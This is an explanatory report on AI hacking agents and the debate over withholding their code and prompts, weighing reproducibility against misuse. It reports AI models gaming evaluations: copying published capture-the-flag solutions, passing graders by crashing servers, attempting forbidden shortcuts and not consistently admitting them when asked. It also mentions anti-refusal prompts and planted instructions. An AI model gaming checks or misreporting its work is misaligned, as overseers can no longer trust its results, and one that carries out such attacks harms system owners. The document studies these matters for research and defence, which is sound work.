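# Withholding the code and prompts of AI hacking agents, and what it costs independent replication

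## What a hacking-agent study contains and what checking it requires

An AI hacking agent is a language model that tries to break into a computer system by repeatedly choosing an action, using a software tool and reading the result. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, mostly to measure what the models can do and to give defenders some warning. In a typical study, they point an agent at a set of deliberately vulnerable systems and count how many it breaks into. Some researchers publish the count but withhold the instructions, program code or logs behind it, because these could help a criminal. Other researchers then have little evidence with which to check the count. How much this secrecy hinders checking, and how much it protects against misuse, varies considerably with the material withheld.

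### How an agent works

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the model receives before it acts: the task, its rules and the *prompt*, the written instructions at the start of the run. In the loop, the model writes a reply, which may revise a plan or request an action such as running a command or loading a web page. The *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the model, carries out the action and returns the result as text, including any error messages. The loop repeats, for a handful of steps or for thousands, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded.

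The scaffold can be very small. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) released a complete one in 630 lines of Python. A planner keeps a running list of tasks and gives each one to a new executor, which issues commands from a machine inside the target network and returns a summary. Each executor starts with an empty memory, which limits how much text the model has to read.

### The parts of a study

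An *exploit* is input or code that makes a software flaw do what an attacker wants. A *CVE* is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. A *one-day vulnerability* is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet patched. An attacker can read the flaw's description but often still has to work out the exploit, because many descriptions give no step-by-step instructions (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*).

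Researchers normally run all this in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates the agent from other systems to varying degrees. In a July 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its agents in sandboxed virtual machines but deliberately gave them internet access, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A study therefore has to state what the agent could reach, as well as that it ran in a sandbox.

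The table lists the parts of a study and how useful each one is to someone checking the result and to someone who wants to attack.

| Part | What a checker learns from it | What an attacker could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which system produced the score, and whether anyone can still run it | The name of a model worth paying for |
| Prompt | How much guidance the model had, and whether hints gave the answer away | Tested instructions that keep an agent on task |
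| Scaffold | Whether the code itself helped, for instance through worked examples | A working program that will also run with a newer model |
| Tools | What the agent could do and reach, above all whether it could search for solutions | A list of software, much of it in everyday use |
| Reference documents | Whether the agent had the solutions in front of it | A reading list, if the documents are public |
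| Target systems | Whether the flaws are realistic, and a place to repeat the test | A practice ground, or a victim if the system is live and unpatched |
| Success criterion | Whether "success" means what the reader assumes | Next to nothing |
| Traces (full logs of each run) | What the agent did in every attempt, failures included | Worked examples of attacks, and usually the prompt as well |

The model version and the success criterion give an attacker almost no help, so safety does not justify omitting them. Such omissions are still common. For *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) read all 72 papers centred on language models that the leading security and software-engineering conferences published on security topics in 2023 and 2024. In 53 of them, the description of the model was too vague to identify which one was used. Most of those papers had nothing to do with hacking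 agents, so habit is a likelier explanation than caution.

The prompt and the reference documents are harder cases because an agent's success can depend heavily on them, so both a checker and an attacker would want to know what they contain. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a detailed prompt and six public documents on web attacks, and it broke into 73% of their test websites. When they removed such components, the success rate fell to as low as 13%.

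Simple mistakes in a scaffold can go unnoticed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that an official scaffold for a customer-service test included actual test questions among its worked examples. They discovered this through an analysis of the logs, after they had finished running the scaffold.

Depending on its tools and the success criterion, an agent can pass a test without doing the hack the test was meant to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found examples when it reviewed the logs of its own agent tests in 2025. Some tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find a secret string to prove it has broken in. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, used their internet access to find published solutions and copy the string. In another set of tasks, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular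 CVE, and an automatic grader watched the target server for a specified effect. The grader recorded successes for several models that produced the effect without using the CVE, in one case by overwhelming the server until it stopped responding.

Only the traces revealed these cases, so the trace is the most valuable item in the table for a checker. It is also the most awkward to release. Happe and Cito's logs record the exact prompt, the model's full reply, and every command with its full output. Publishing the trace of a successful attack therefore also publishes the prompt and a demonstration of the attack.

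### Counting successes

A language model can behave differently on each run, so researchers usually let it attack each target several times. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on hacking prototypes and found a median of five runs per model. Researchers can summarize such runs with the *single-attempt success rate*, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or with *pass at 5*, which is the share of targets on which at least one of five attempts succeeds.

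In an invented example, an agent attacks ten targets five times each and gets into eight of them exactly once. Its single-attempt rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, and its pass at 5 is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A rival agent breaks into two of the targets every time and never into the other eight. It scores 20% on both measures, which is slightly above the first agent's single-attempt rate but only a quarter of its pass at 5.

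The gap between pass at 5 and the per-attempt success rate is also wide in practice. The agent in the website study reached 73.3% at pass at 5 and 42.7% per attempt, and the agent in the one-day study reached 86.7% and 40.0%. Fang and colleagues defend pass at 5 because a cyberattack has to succeed only once. That is fair when the attacker can retry freely. But Happe and Cito note that on a real network, a failed attempt may crash the target, lock an account or set off an intrusion alarm. The remaining tries may then be much less useful.

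Pass at 5 also makes repetition noisier than the headline figure suggests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. For *p* = 0.2 that is about 67%, so an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The agent broke into eleven websites, three of them on only one attempt in five. If the true success rate for each of those three was 20%, a second team that repeated the study correctly should expect to miss about one of them by chance. A checker therefore needs the results for each target, and preferably the means to run more than five attempts.

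### Three kinds of checking

*Trace inspection* means reading the logs of completed runs. It requires the traces, the prompt, the rules of the task and the success criterion. Kirgis and colleagues stress that an evaluator cannot classify a shortcut as cheating without the full set of instructions the agent had. Trace inspection does not require the model or the targets, which can take substantial resources to run. Happe and Cito released their logs partly because the practice network they attacked needs 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory and 190 gigabytes of disk space.

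A reader of traces can establish whether a reported break-in was real and whether it used the intended flaw. This matters because AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in the analysis attempted a forbidden shortcut in at least some of its hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score. A reader cannot establish from traces how often the result would recur, and needs complete logs from the researchers to check even a single run.

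*Reproduction* means rerunning the researchers' own artifacts to see whether the reported result returns. It takes nearly everything in the table: code, prompt, documents, tools, targets, success criterion and the same model version. The old traces are useful for comparison but not essential. Targets are often the obstacle. In their review, Happe and Cito distinguish between target sets that researchers released, documented well enough for others to rebuild (for example, by listing the CVEs), or described only in broad categories. Broad categories are not enough to reproduce a study. Rebuilding targets from a list of CVEs still takes work, and Fang and colleagues had to discard many candidate flaws from their one-day study because of unspecified dependencies, broken software containers or vague descriptions.

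Another weakness of a faithful reproduction is that it repeats the original study's mistakes. A scaffold that contains test questions, for example, will inflate the reproduced score as much as the original.

In a *re-implementation*, the checker builds a new agent from the published description and uses it to test the claim. The checker needs a clear account of the method, identifiable targets, the success criterion and the model version, but not the researchers' code and not necessarily their prompt. Success is strong evidence for the claim because it indicates that the result does not depend on a quirk of the original program. Failure is much harder to interpret, since the claim may be wrong or the new prompt may just be worse than the original.

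An experiment by Evertz and colleagues shows that an imprecise model name can change the result of a replication. They re-implemented a published method for detecting hateful posts, using the original data and prompt template. The original publication named the model only as GPT-4, so they tried three OpenAI releases from that line. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts caught ranged from 41% to 82%. A team that tested only the weakest release could have concluded that the method did not work. Hacking agents run for many more steps than a text classifier, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less sensitive to the choice of release.

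### Older customs for publishing flaws

Long before language models, security researchers' arguments about what to publish produced two customs. Under *full disclosure*, the finder of a flaw publishes it so that users know about it and the vendor has to act. Under *coordinated disclosure*, which many people call responsible disclosure, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, allows an agreed time for a patch and then publishes. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe practitioners defending full disclosure as essential to defenders' awareness, while vendors and computer emergency response teams preferred coordination. Many CVE entries appear at the end of coordinated disclosure, after the vendor has had the chance to write a patch. The flaws they describe become one-day vulnerabilities on systems that lack the patch.

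Both customs assume a flaw in a particular product and someone responsible for fixing it, so they fit agents poorly. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students a method of attack, and they consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible because an agent has no single target whose owner the researcher could warn. There is also no patch to wait for, and the danger may grow with time, since anyone who has the scaffold can later attach a stronger model to it. Full disclosure is less useful too, because it is meant to pressure a vendor into fixing its product, and no software vendor can repair an agent that attacks everyone's products.

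Happe and colleagues hold that researchers should report the individual flaws an agent discovers to the affected vendors, just as they would report flaws found by a person. The closest thing the agent itself has to a vendor is the company that provides its model, which can restrict that model but not a competitor's.

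## What has been held back, by whom and how often

The fullest record of deliberate withholding comes from computer scientist Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The group posted three papers on hacking agents in February, April and June 2024, withheld the prompts for all three, and explained why. Most other researchers who build such agents either publish their code or prompts or don't discuss whether to release them.

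### The three Illinois papers

For the February paper, Fang and colleagues set up sandboxed websites with 15 flaws, ranging from ones open to textbook database attacks to ones that required combining two techniques. They told the agent to hack each site but not which flaw to look for. Using OpenAI's GPT-4, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%) at least once in five attempts. It exploited one using the older GPT-3.5 and none using any of eight openly available models.

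The researchers then picked about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained and tested the GPT-4 agent on them. The agent found a flaw in one. The researchers could not find contact details for the site's creator, so they did not name the site. That decision follows the usual practice in coordinated disclosure and is separate from the decision to withhold the prompt.

In April, Fang and colleagues moved on to real software, collecting 15 publicly known flaws in open-source products, including website plug-ins, Python packages and a program for managing software containers. Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Others have since disputed this result. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one (7%). Nine other models and two popular vulnerability scanners exploited none, although the researchers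 could not run the scanners on several of the flaws.

The June paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested the harder case, in which the agents get no description of the flaw. One agent explores the website and makes a plan, a second assigns tasks, and six others carry out the attacks, most of them specializing in a single technique. A *zero-day vulnerability* is a flaw that the owner of the system does not know about. The flaws in this test had CVE entries, but the entries were newer than GPT-4's training data and the agents did not receive them. The agents exploited 53% of the flaws when given five attempts at each, and 33% of individual attempts succeeded.

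Those figures fell in a revised version of the paper, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The team of agents now had a success rate of 42% within five attempts (pass at 5) and 18% per attempt. The researchers had also replaced two of the target flaws. The revised paper does not give a success rate for each target, so readers cannot work out how much of the drop comes from the replacements.

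### What readers received

The table compares what the group made public in each case. For the June paper it describes the 2026 version.

| | Websites (February 2024) | One-day flaws (April 2024) | Teams of agents (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Withheld; offered to researchers on request | Withheld; offered on request | Withheld; no offer, but an outline in an appendix |
| Agent code | Withheld; "specific details" offered to researchers on request | Not published; the stated policy covers only the prompt | Withheld; no offer |
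| Reference documents | Topics published, titles withheld | The public CVE descriptions | 15 titles published |
| Target set-ups | A short description of each flaw; no copies of the websites | CVE numbers for 14 flaws and a citation for the other; no ready-made set-ups | CVE numbers for all 14 flaws; no ready-made set-ups |
| Traces | Not published; the main steps of two attacks | Not published; the main steps of one attack | Not published; a summary of one run |
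| Results for each target | Success rate for every flaw | The two flaws the agent never exploited, but no success rates | A few successes and failures |
| Model version | "GPT-4" | "GPT-4", with the end date of its training data | Exact release |

The published descriptions of the prompts give the strategy but not the wording. According to the February paper, the best prompt encouraged the model to be creative, try different strategies, follow promising ones through and try something new after a failure. The April prompt took a similar approach and was 1,056 *tokens* (the word fragments a language model reads) long, or very roughly 800 English words. The 2026 appendix lists the components of the team's prompts: statements meant to stop the model from refusing, the general task, and each agent's role, knowledge and permitted actions.

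The group became more open about reference documents. In February the researchers disclosed only the topics of their six public documents, withholding the titles because of "the sensitivity of this work". In 2026 they named 15 documents, including a textbook on database attacks and talks from Black Hat, a security conference. This list may still be incomplete, because Zhu and colleagues write that each specialist agent had five or six documents, but the longest list for any one agent has four.

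The documents can affect a result in ways a reader would want to examine. When the researchers reran the team of agents with o3, a newer OpenAI model, the agents did slightly worse than with GPT-4. The researchers read the traces and found that in 30% of attempts o3 had copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the target website.

None of the three papers came with ready-made targets. An outsider could try to rebuild those in the April and June papers from the CVE numbers given. The group built the February websites itself, so an outsider could build sites with the same kinds of flaw but would not know whether they were as hard to break into as the originals.

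Readers also have to take the scoring largely on trust. For the April paper, the researchers judged by hand whether each exploit had worked, and for the June paper they did so by reading the traces, which they have not published. The 2026 paper summarizes one run in fair detail, including both failed and successful attempts, but the summary covers a single website that the researchers chose as an example of success.

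### The reasons the researchers gave

In February, Fang and colleagues withheld their code and detailed instructions, citing practice in traditional computer security. They wrote that researchers in that field commonly describe an attack in general terms but keep back such details so that defenders can put protections in place. In their own case, they judged that "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits". They informed OpenAI of their findings before publication. Unlike researchers who follow coordinated disclosure, they set no date for a later release, and they named no protection that would make one acceptable.

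In the April paper, Fang and colleagues give a more specific reason for withholding their prompts. They had again told OpenAI in advance, and they report that the company "explicitly requested" that they not release the prompts publicly, so they offered the prompts only on request. They added that many papers on advanced models and on security leave out details for ethical reasons, citing the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as an example.

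In the April paper, the same researchers are themselves hindered by withholding when they compare their agent with another team's, which was tested at about the same time and seemed to perform much worse. The other team had not released the details of its agent, so, the researchers write, "it is difficult to understand the performance differences". They guessed that the prompt accounted for most of the gap.

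By 2026 the restriction was broader. Zhu and colleagues write that they are releasing neither code nor prompts because OpenAI asked them to keep their agents confidential. The group had reported that the April request covered only the prompts. The 2026 paper also omits the offer to supply material on request. To further justify withholding the material, the researchers cite their two earlier papers and vulnerability disclosure guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

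The group does not quote OpenAI's requests or give the company's reasons for them. In a University of Illinois news story, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), an OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers for sharing their work and said the company did not want people to use its tools for malicious purposes. The quoted comment does not mention prompts or confidentiality. In the same story, Kang suggests a similar division for the models themselves, with a limited version for the public and a less restricted one for authorized developers.

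In February the group offered access on request to "researchers", and its April offer did not specify a recipient. Neither paper explains how the group would check who was asking, what conditions it would attach or whether a recipient could pass the material on. The group's later papers and the news story do not report whether anyone asked or what they received.

The 2026 conference also published the revised June paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a standard form on responsible research. The researchers left blank the questions about potential risks and whether they had created code or data. This probably means little, since they also left almost every other question blank and they discuss the risk of misuse in the paper.

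### What the group released later

The group has since published a set of targets, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tests hacking agents on 40 publicly known flaws in web applications, all rated critical. For each flaw, the benchmark includes software containers that run the vulnerable application, an automatic grader that checks whether an attack has worked, and a reference exploit to prove that the flaw is real. The group put the benchmark's data and code on GitHub.

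This provides what the 2024 papers lacked, but for new flaws. The group typically spent between 5 and 24 person-hours setting up each vulnerable application and reproducing its exploit. At that rate, an outsider would need between 75 and 360 hours to rebuild the 15 targets of the one-day study, before writing any of the agent.

Secrecy about the 2024 agents continued after *CVE-Bench* was published. A year later, in the revised June paper, the group still declined to release the team's code and prompts, and still cited the February and April papers as precedents. An outsider can therefore test a new agent on the group's targets, but cannot rerun the agents behind the 73%, 87% and 42% results from the public record.

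### How common withholding is

The Illinois papers have drawn a lot of attention, so they are a poor guide to what researchers usually do. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) provides better evidence by auditing how researchers who build hacking agents report on ethics. An early version covered 15 papers, and the 2026 version covers 54, all from 2023 to 2026.

Happe and Cito included a paper only if it presented a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and reported results from running it. Systems that ask a person to approve each command also counted. The agent had to be the paper's main contribution, so they excluded benchmarks and evaluations of what models can do. They also excluded programs that only solve self-contained puzzles or only generate exploits. Their results therefore do not cover work like *CVE-Bench* or the tests that government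 institutes run.

In June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Because much of this research appears only as preprints, which Scopus tends to miss, they also went through papers that cite either of two early and influential studies of hacking agents, and kept 19 of 186. The February website paper is not in the final set. It cites neither study, so the second search could not have found it.

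Happe and Cito then scored each paper on eleven points, one of which was whether its researchers had released their code or prompts. They derived the points from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US government document on research ethics in computing, and from the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. Happe did the initial scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also scored the papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. This method is weaker than having two people score everything independently, but whether code or prompts were released is easier to judge than most of the other points.

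| What the researchers did with code and prompts | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Published offensive prompts but not the code | 6 | 11% |
| Refused or restricted release for stated security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention the matter | 23 | 43% |

Papers that are silent about withholding are almost six times as common as papers that declare it. The audit cannot explain the silence, because Happe and Cito looked only at what each paper contained. Some of the 23 silent teams may have held back out of caution, while others may have had commercial reasons or may not have wanted to tidy up their code for strangers. Habit is probably also a factor, since many security papers don't even identify the model they used. Happe and Cito also consider the most charitable reading, that all 23 teams were trying to prevent misuse, which would raise withholding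 for safety from 7% of the papers to 50%.

Why the code is missing makes little difference at first to an outsider who wants to check a result. But a declared policy of withholding it can come with an offer of access, as it did in the February and April papers, and critics can dispute the stated reason.

The audit found only four declared cases. Two are the Illinois group's April and June papers. The other two, both from 2026, are a tool for testing wireless networks and a multi-agent system for testing computer networks. Counting the February paper as well would give the Illinois group three of five declared cases. All four cases in the audit came from the search through citations. Among the 35 peer-reviewed papers from Scopus, Happe and Cito found no refusals or restrictions of release on security grounds.

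The share of papers with public code may be slightly high because five of the 54 are by Happe, Cito and their collaborators, and at least four of those come with code. Without those four, the share would be 17 of 50, or 34%.

The audit also covers whether researchers acknowledge *dual use*, the possibility that someone could turn a defensive or scientific tool to harmful ends. They did so in 19 of the 27 papers where they released code or prompts (70%) and in 12 of the 27 where they released neither (44%). The difference is only seven papers, but it suggests that researchers who publish their agents are often aware of the danger and go ahead anyway. It doesn't show that people who withhold for safety think less about misuse, because researchers declared a policy in only four of the 27 papers where they released neither, and said nothing about withholding in the other 23.

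Of the 54 papers, 57% acknowledged dual use, but only 15%, four papers in each group, reported a concrete measure against it. Happe and Cito counted restricted release as such a measure, along with reporting flaws or bypassed safeguards and giving defenders advice specific to language models. In the group that released nothing, the four were the papers that declared they were withholding material, and they reported no other concrete measure.

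## The argument for withholding

Researchers who withhold a hacking agent usually explain why in a few sentences. The fuller argument draws on debates that are older than language models. Writing for Microsoft after a year of damaging computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the security community for giving criminals the blueprints. For hacking agents, a strong version of the argument has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false:

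1. A user can point an agent at any target, whereas an exploit works against one flaw. This is false if an agent needs substantial rebuilding for each new target.
2. A working package of code and prompts lowers the skill an attacker needs. This is false if people without the package do about as well.
3. Published code becomes more dangerous when someone connects a better model, even if nobody improves the code. This is false if old scaffolds add nothing to new models.
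4. Nobody can undo a release, but a researcher who withholds something can still release it later. This is false if the material loses its value to other researchers in the meantime.
5. Readers can learn that the danger exists without receiving the tool. This is false if the announcement alone gives attackers most of what they need.

The conclusion is that researchers should announce what an agent can do but keep its code and prompts private, at least until defenders have some protection. This follows only if withholding prevents more harm than it causes for defenders and other researchers. In their February 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues judged that it does, but did not explain how they weighed the harms on each side.

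### Any target and almost any user

An exploit becomes less useful as owners patch the flaw it targets, but an agent can move on to another flaw. In the April 2024 study, Fang and colleagues used a single agent against quite different kinds of software. They had also tried the February agent on real websites, but it found a flaw in only one, which held no personal information. The ability to aim an agent at any target therefore doesn't mean that it can break in.

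Happe and colleagues build a broader argument on this generality. They describe agents as *indeterminate* in their actions, their impact and their users. The model chooses its actions afresh in each run, and the reasons it gives may be made up afterwards. The agent's impact is open-ended because it has an abstract goal and a wide range of tools. It might even follow instructions planted on one website and attack another. Its users could be anyone, because a beginner can now pay for access to a model, whereas this work once required long training that usually taught some professional ethics.

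Earlier tools had only some of these properties. A fuzzer, which feeds unusual inputs to a program to find bugs, may discover almost anything, but it only lists what it finds. Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, made attacks available to many more people, but its exploits form a fixed set and the operator chooses the target. Happe and colleagues argue that when an earlier tool lacked one limit, the others compensated, and that agents are the first offensive tools to lack all three.

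The claim rests on examples rather than measurements, and it is probably too strong for the agents of 2024. Those agents failed often, and the successful ones depended on a commercial model whose provider could cut off access. Their unpredictability is also a nuisance to an attacker who wants to enter one particular network quietly, though it matters much less to a criminal who will take any victim and does not mind crashing servers.

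### How much skill the package replaces

Culp's evidence, quoted in a sceptical article in The Register (2001), was that the worms used published techniques and in some cases even the same file names and identical exploit code. The copying suggests that publication saved the worm writers some work, but it does not show that they would have failed without it.

The February study is a more direct test for agents. When Fang and colleagues removed either the detailed prompt or the reference documents, the agent exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. The group withheld both the prompt and the documents, which a beginner would struggle to replace. The group also estimated that a successful attack cost $9.81 with the agent, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. These rough figures leave out the work of building the agent, which a released package would save.

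The code itself is a smaller obstacle. Fang and colleagues wrote that standard tools could provide the February agent's capabilities in as few as 85 lines of code, and the entire April agent took 91. A competent programmer could write something similar fairly quickly, so the package mainly saves beginners work.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers skilled enough to use a publication but not to have worked out its contents themselves. A new insight is most useful to highly capable attackers, while code is most useful to less capable ones, because experts can often reconstruct it from the paper.

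By this reasoning, the Illinois policy of describing the method but withholding the code and prompts mainly denies help to less skilled attackers. It is reasonable if the main worry is a large number of amateurs and they would use research code. It offers little protection against a government or a well-organized gang.

### Old code and new models

The February agent was far more successful with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. If the group had built the same agent a year or two earlier and tested it only with GPT-3.5, it would have looked almost harmless, so publishing the code would have seemed safe. Anyone with a copy could later have connected it to GPT-4. More recently, Happe and colleagues reported that Cochise's success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the generation of models released around November 2025.

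Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a line of research by the methods it is likely to lead to. Their example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics objected that its text was too hard to control for use in a disinformation campaign, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Few builders of hacking agents look ahead this way. In their audit, Happe and Cito found nine papers that discussed the effect of future models, and only two of those said that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

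A newer model does not always help, as the Illinois group found when it tried o3. More fundamentally, if most of the improvement comes from the model, the old scaffold may no longer be worth protecting. Happe and Cito defended releasing Cochise by arguing that the offensive capability comes from the models, whose progress they found "especially concerning", rather than from their small scaffold. They also noted that researchers have been replacing complicated scaffolds with simpler ones as models improve.

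That process was not complete when they wrote. In their pilot runs, a minimal scaffold designed for ordinary programming achieved the first break-in on a practice network but did not go on to take over several machines. Scaffolds also seem to help smaller models more, and many small models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. No provider can shut out an attacker who has done so. The case for withholding a scaffold is therefore stronger when it makes a small open-weight model dangerous than when it slightly improves a leading commercial one.

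### What a researcher can take back

Researchers who withhold a program can still release it later, as some have, but they cannot recall it once strangers have copied it. For example, Grover's developers at first gave the larger versions of their 2019 model, which wrote fake news articles, only to researchers who emailed them. They published those versions several months later.

Happe and colleagues give several reasons why releasing an agent with built-in safeguards may not be a workable compromise. Requiring a person to approve each command can prevent accidents, but a criminal will approve the attack. Anyone with the source code can look for the safeguards and remove them. Keeping the source code private helps less than it used to, because language models can reconstruct source code from a finished program. Even an intact safeguard may fail when a user connects a stronger model that can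 get around it, and the agent's author can't prevent the change.

Withholding can't be fully undone either. If the provider retires the original model version before the researchers publish their prompt, other teams can't rerun the experiment. They can try the prompt on a newer model, but that tests a different claim. A delay of a few months may do little damage, but one of years, as with the Illinois agents, could make reproduction impossible.

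### Knowing that an attack is possible

One objection is that attackers can already learn where to look from the announcement. If it is dangerous for people to know that these agents exist, a paper that reports an 87% success rate has already revealed that, and withholding 800 words of prompt may achieve little.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides useful terms for this objection. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a particularly promising idea, even if it is already public.

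The code and prompts of a hacking agent are a data hazard. Announcing that the agent works creates an idea hazard and an attention hazard, and Bostrom takes both seriously. Attackers have many options and limited time, so pointing out a good one helps them. Showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. Besides showing that their agents worked, the Illinois papers named the model that succeeded, listed those that failed, identified the software framework and summarized the strategy in the prompt. The February paper added that OpenAI's public service did not block the attacks at the time.

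Defenders of withholding can reply that knowing an attack is possible differs from being able to carry it out. A reader of the February paper would still have had to write a prompt, choose documents and get the agent to work. The agent performed poorly without the detailed prompt and the documents, which gives a rough idea of how much work remained. A determined reader could do some of that work by following the published summary, but none of these studies measured how much. Even experts may have had this difficulty, since Fang and colleagues suspected that the prompt largely explained another research team's weaker results.

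This reply works better for some attackers than for others. Bostrom points out that a well-prepared developer may need only a general idea as guidance, such as the idea of a bomb based on nuclear fission. Withholding an agent's details would at most delay such a person. Visible secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden material is valuable.

Bostrom writes that even when information is hazardous, the best response in many cases is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. That warning applies to Culp, whose employer made most of the software involved in the incidents, and to any model provider that asks researchers to keep quiet about what its product can do.

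### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The five premises concern what attackers gain, but defenders read the same papers. Shevlane and Dafoe's model compares what each side gains, starting with the attackers.

The first step is to estimate how many attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another. The more who would, the less difference publication makes. Two master's students at Brown University made this point about GPT-2 by building and publishing their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, including those who could not reproduce the work themselves. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish anyway, because every team could say that. They argue that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

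Attackers' ability to use published research depends on whether they follow it, whether the publication contains everything they need, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to attack. A working agent comes much closer to providing everything they need than a description does.

The model then applies the same questions to defenders and adds some more: how many more people would work on a defence because of the publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. Higher stakes magnify the result in either direction, so a flaw in Facebook counts for more than one in a small website. Researchers can repeat the exercise for each form of release, such as results alone, detailed methods, code or an easy-to-use tool, and compare the answers.

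Under the model, it is usually better to disclose an ordinary software flaw after warning the vendor. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe were more pessimistic about AI because its misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can remove the habit of recognizing people by voice. The researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

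Hacking agents fall between these two cases. They attack software, which people can patch, so the social argument for pessimism applies only weakly. But a paper about an agent often reveals no new flaw for a vendor to fix. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the one-day vulnerabilities in the April study have a defence that does not reach everyone. Publishing the prompt would do little to make slow owners install patches sooner, although defenders could use a published agent to test their own systems.

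The model also leaves out every benefit of publication other than security, including scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the model as only one input to a decision about publishing. Even if releasing an agent helped attackers more than defenders, letting others check the result could still justify the release.

Happe and colleagues also argue for withholding only some tools. They say researchers have an "ethical imperative" to withhold a tool if it helps malicious users significantly more than it helps defenders. They expect agents to favour attackers in the short term and see reason to discuss proportionate restrictions until defenders are better prepared or reliable controls exist. When a project develops both attacks and defences, they recommend *structured access* to the attack components, meaning people can use these components only through an interface where the owner can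 monitor and limit their activity.

They also want researchers to publish more about the risks. Under their proposals, journals and conferences would require authors to assess how much the work helps attackers and defenders, what safeguards it has, how easily others could deploy it and whether anyone could reverse the release. Authors would explain what their scaffold refuses to do, what it cannot prevent and how someone might modify it. They would test at least two models and name the exact versions, so that readers could tell how much the scaffold contributed.

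## The argument for publishing

Security researchers have long presumed that work should be published unless whoever wants to withhold something can show that releasing it would do harm. But the Illinois group described its secrecy as normal practice in the field. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, found this "somewhat strange".

### Rohlf's case against secrecy

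Rohlf, a security researcher, pointed out that the attacks in the February 2024 paper were not new. Established tools such as sqlmap and Burp already found and exploited the same kinds of flaw, often by trying many inputs until one worked. One of the harder attacks extracts data from a website that returns no error messages, and Rohlf recalled automating that kind of attack more than 15 years earlier. He thought readers would have learned a lot about the findings from the prompts and test websites, and that publishing them was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

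Kang partly agreed about novelty, saying of the April agent in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that it "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". But the worry about release was mainly about non-experts. Someone using sqlmap has to suspect a database flaw first, whereas the February agent chose its own attack, so it could still let more people carry out old attacks. Fang and colleagues did not run the existing tools on their test websites, so neither side could say how much the agent added to what a beginner can already download.

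Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, accepted that the researchers had a right to withhold their material, but did not believe that releasing any of it would endanger people or systems. He had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws himself. He argued that defenders should assume "bad actors are already in possession of similar tools", and that secrecy therefore only keeps "good actors" from getting information they need.

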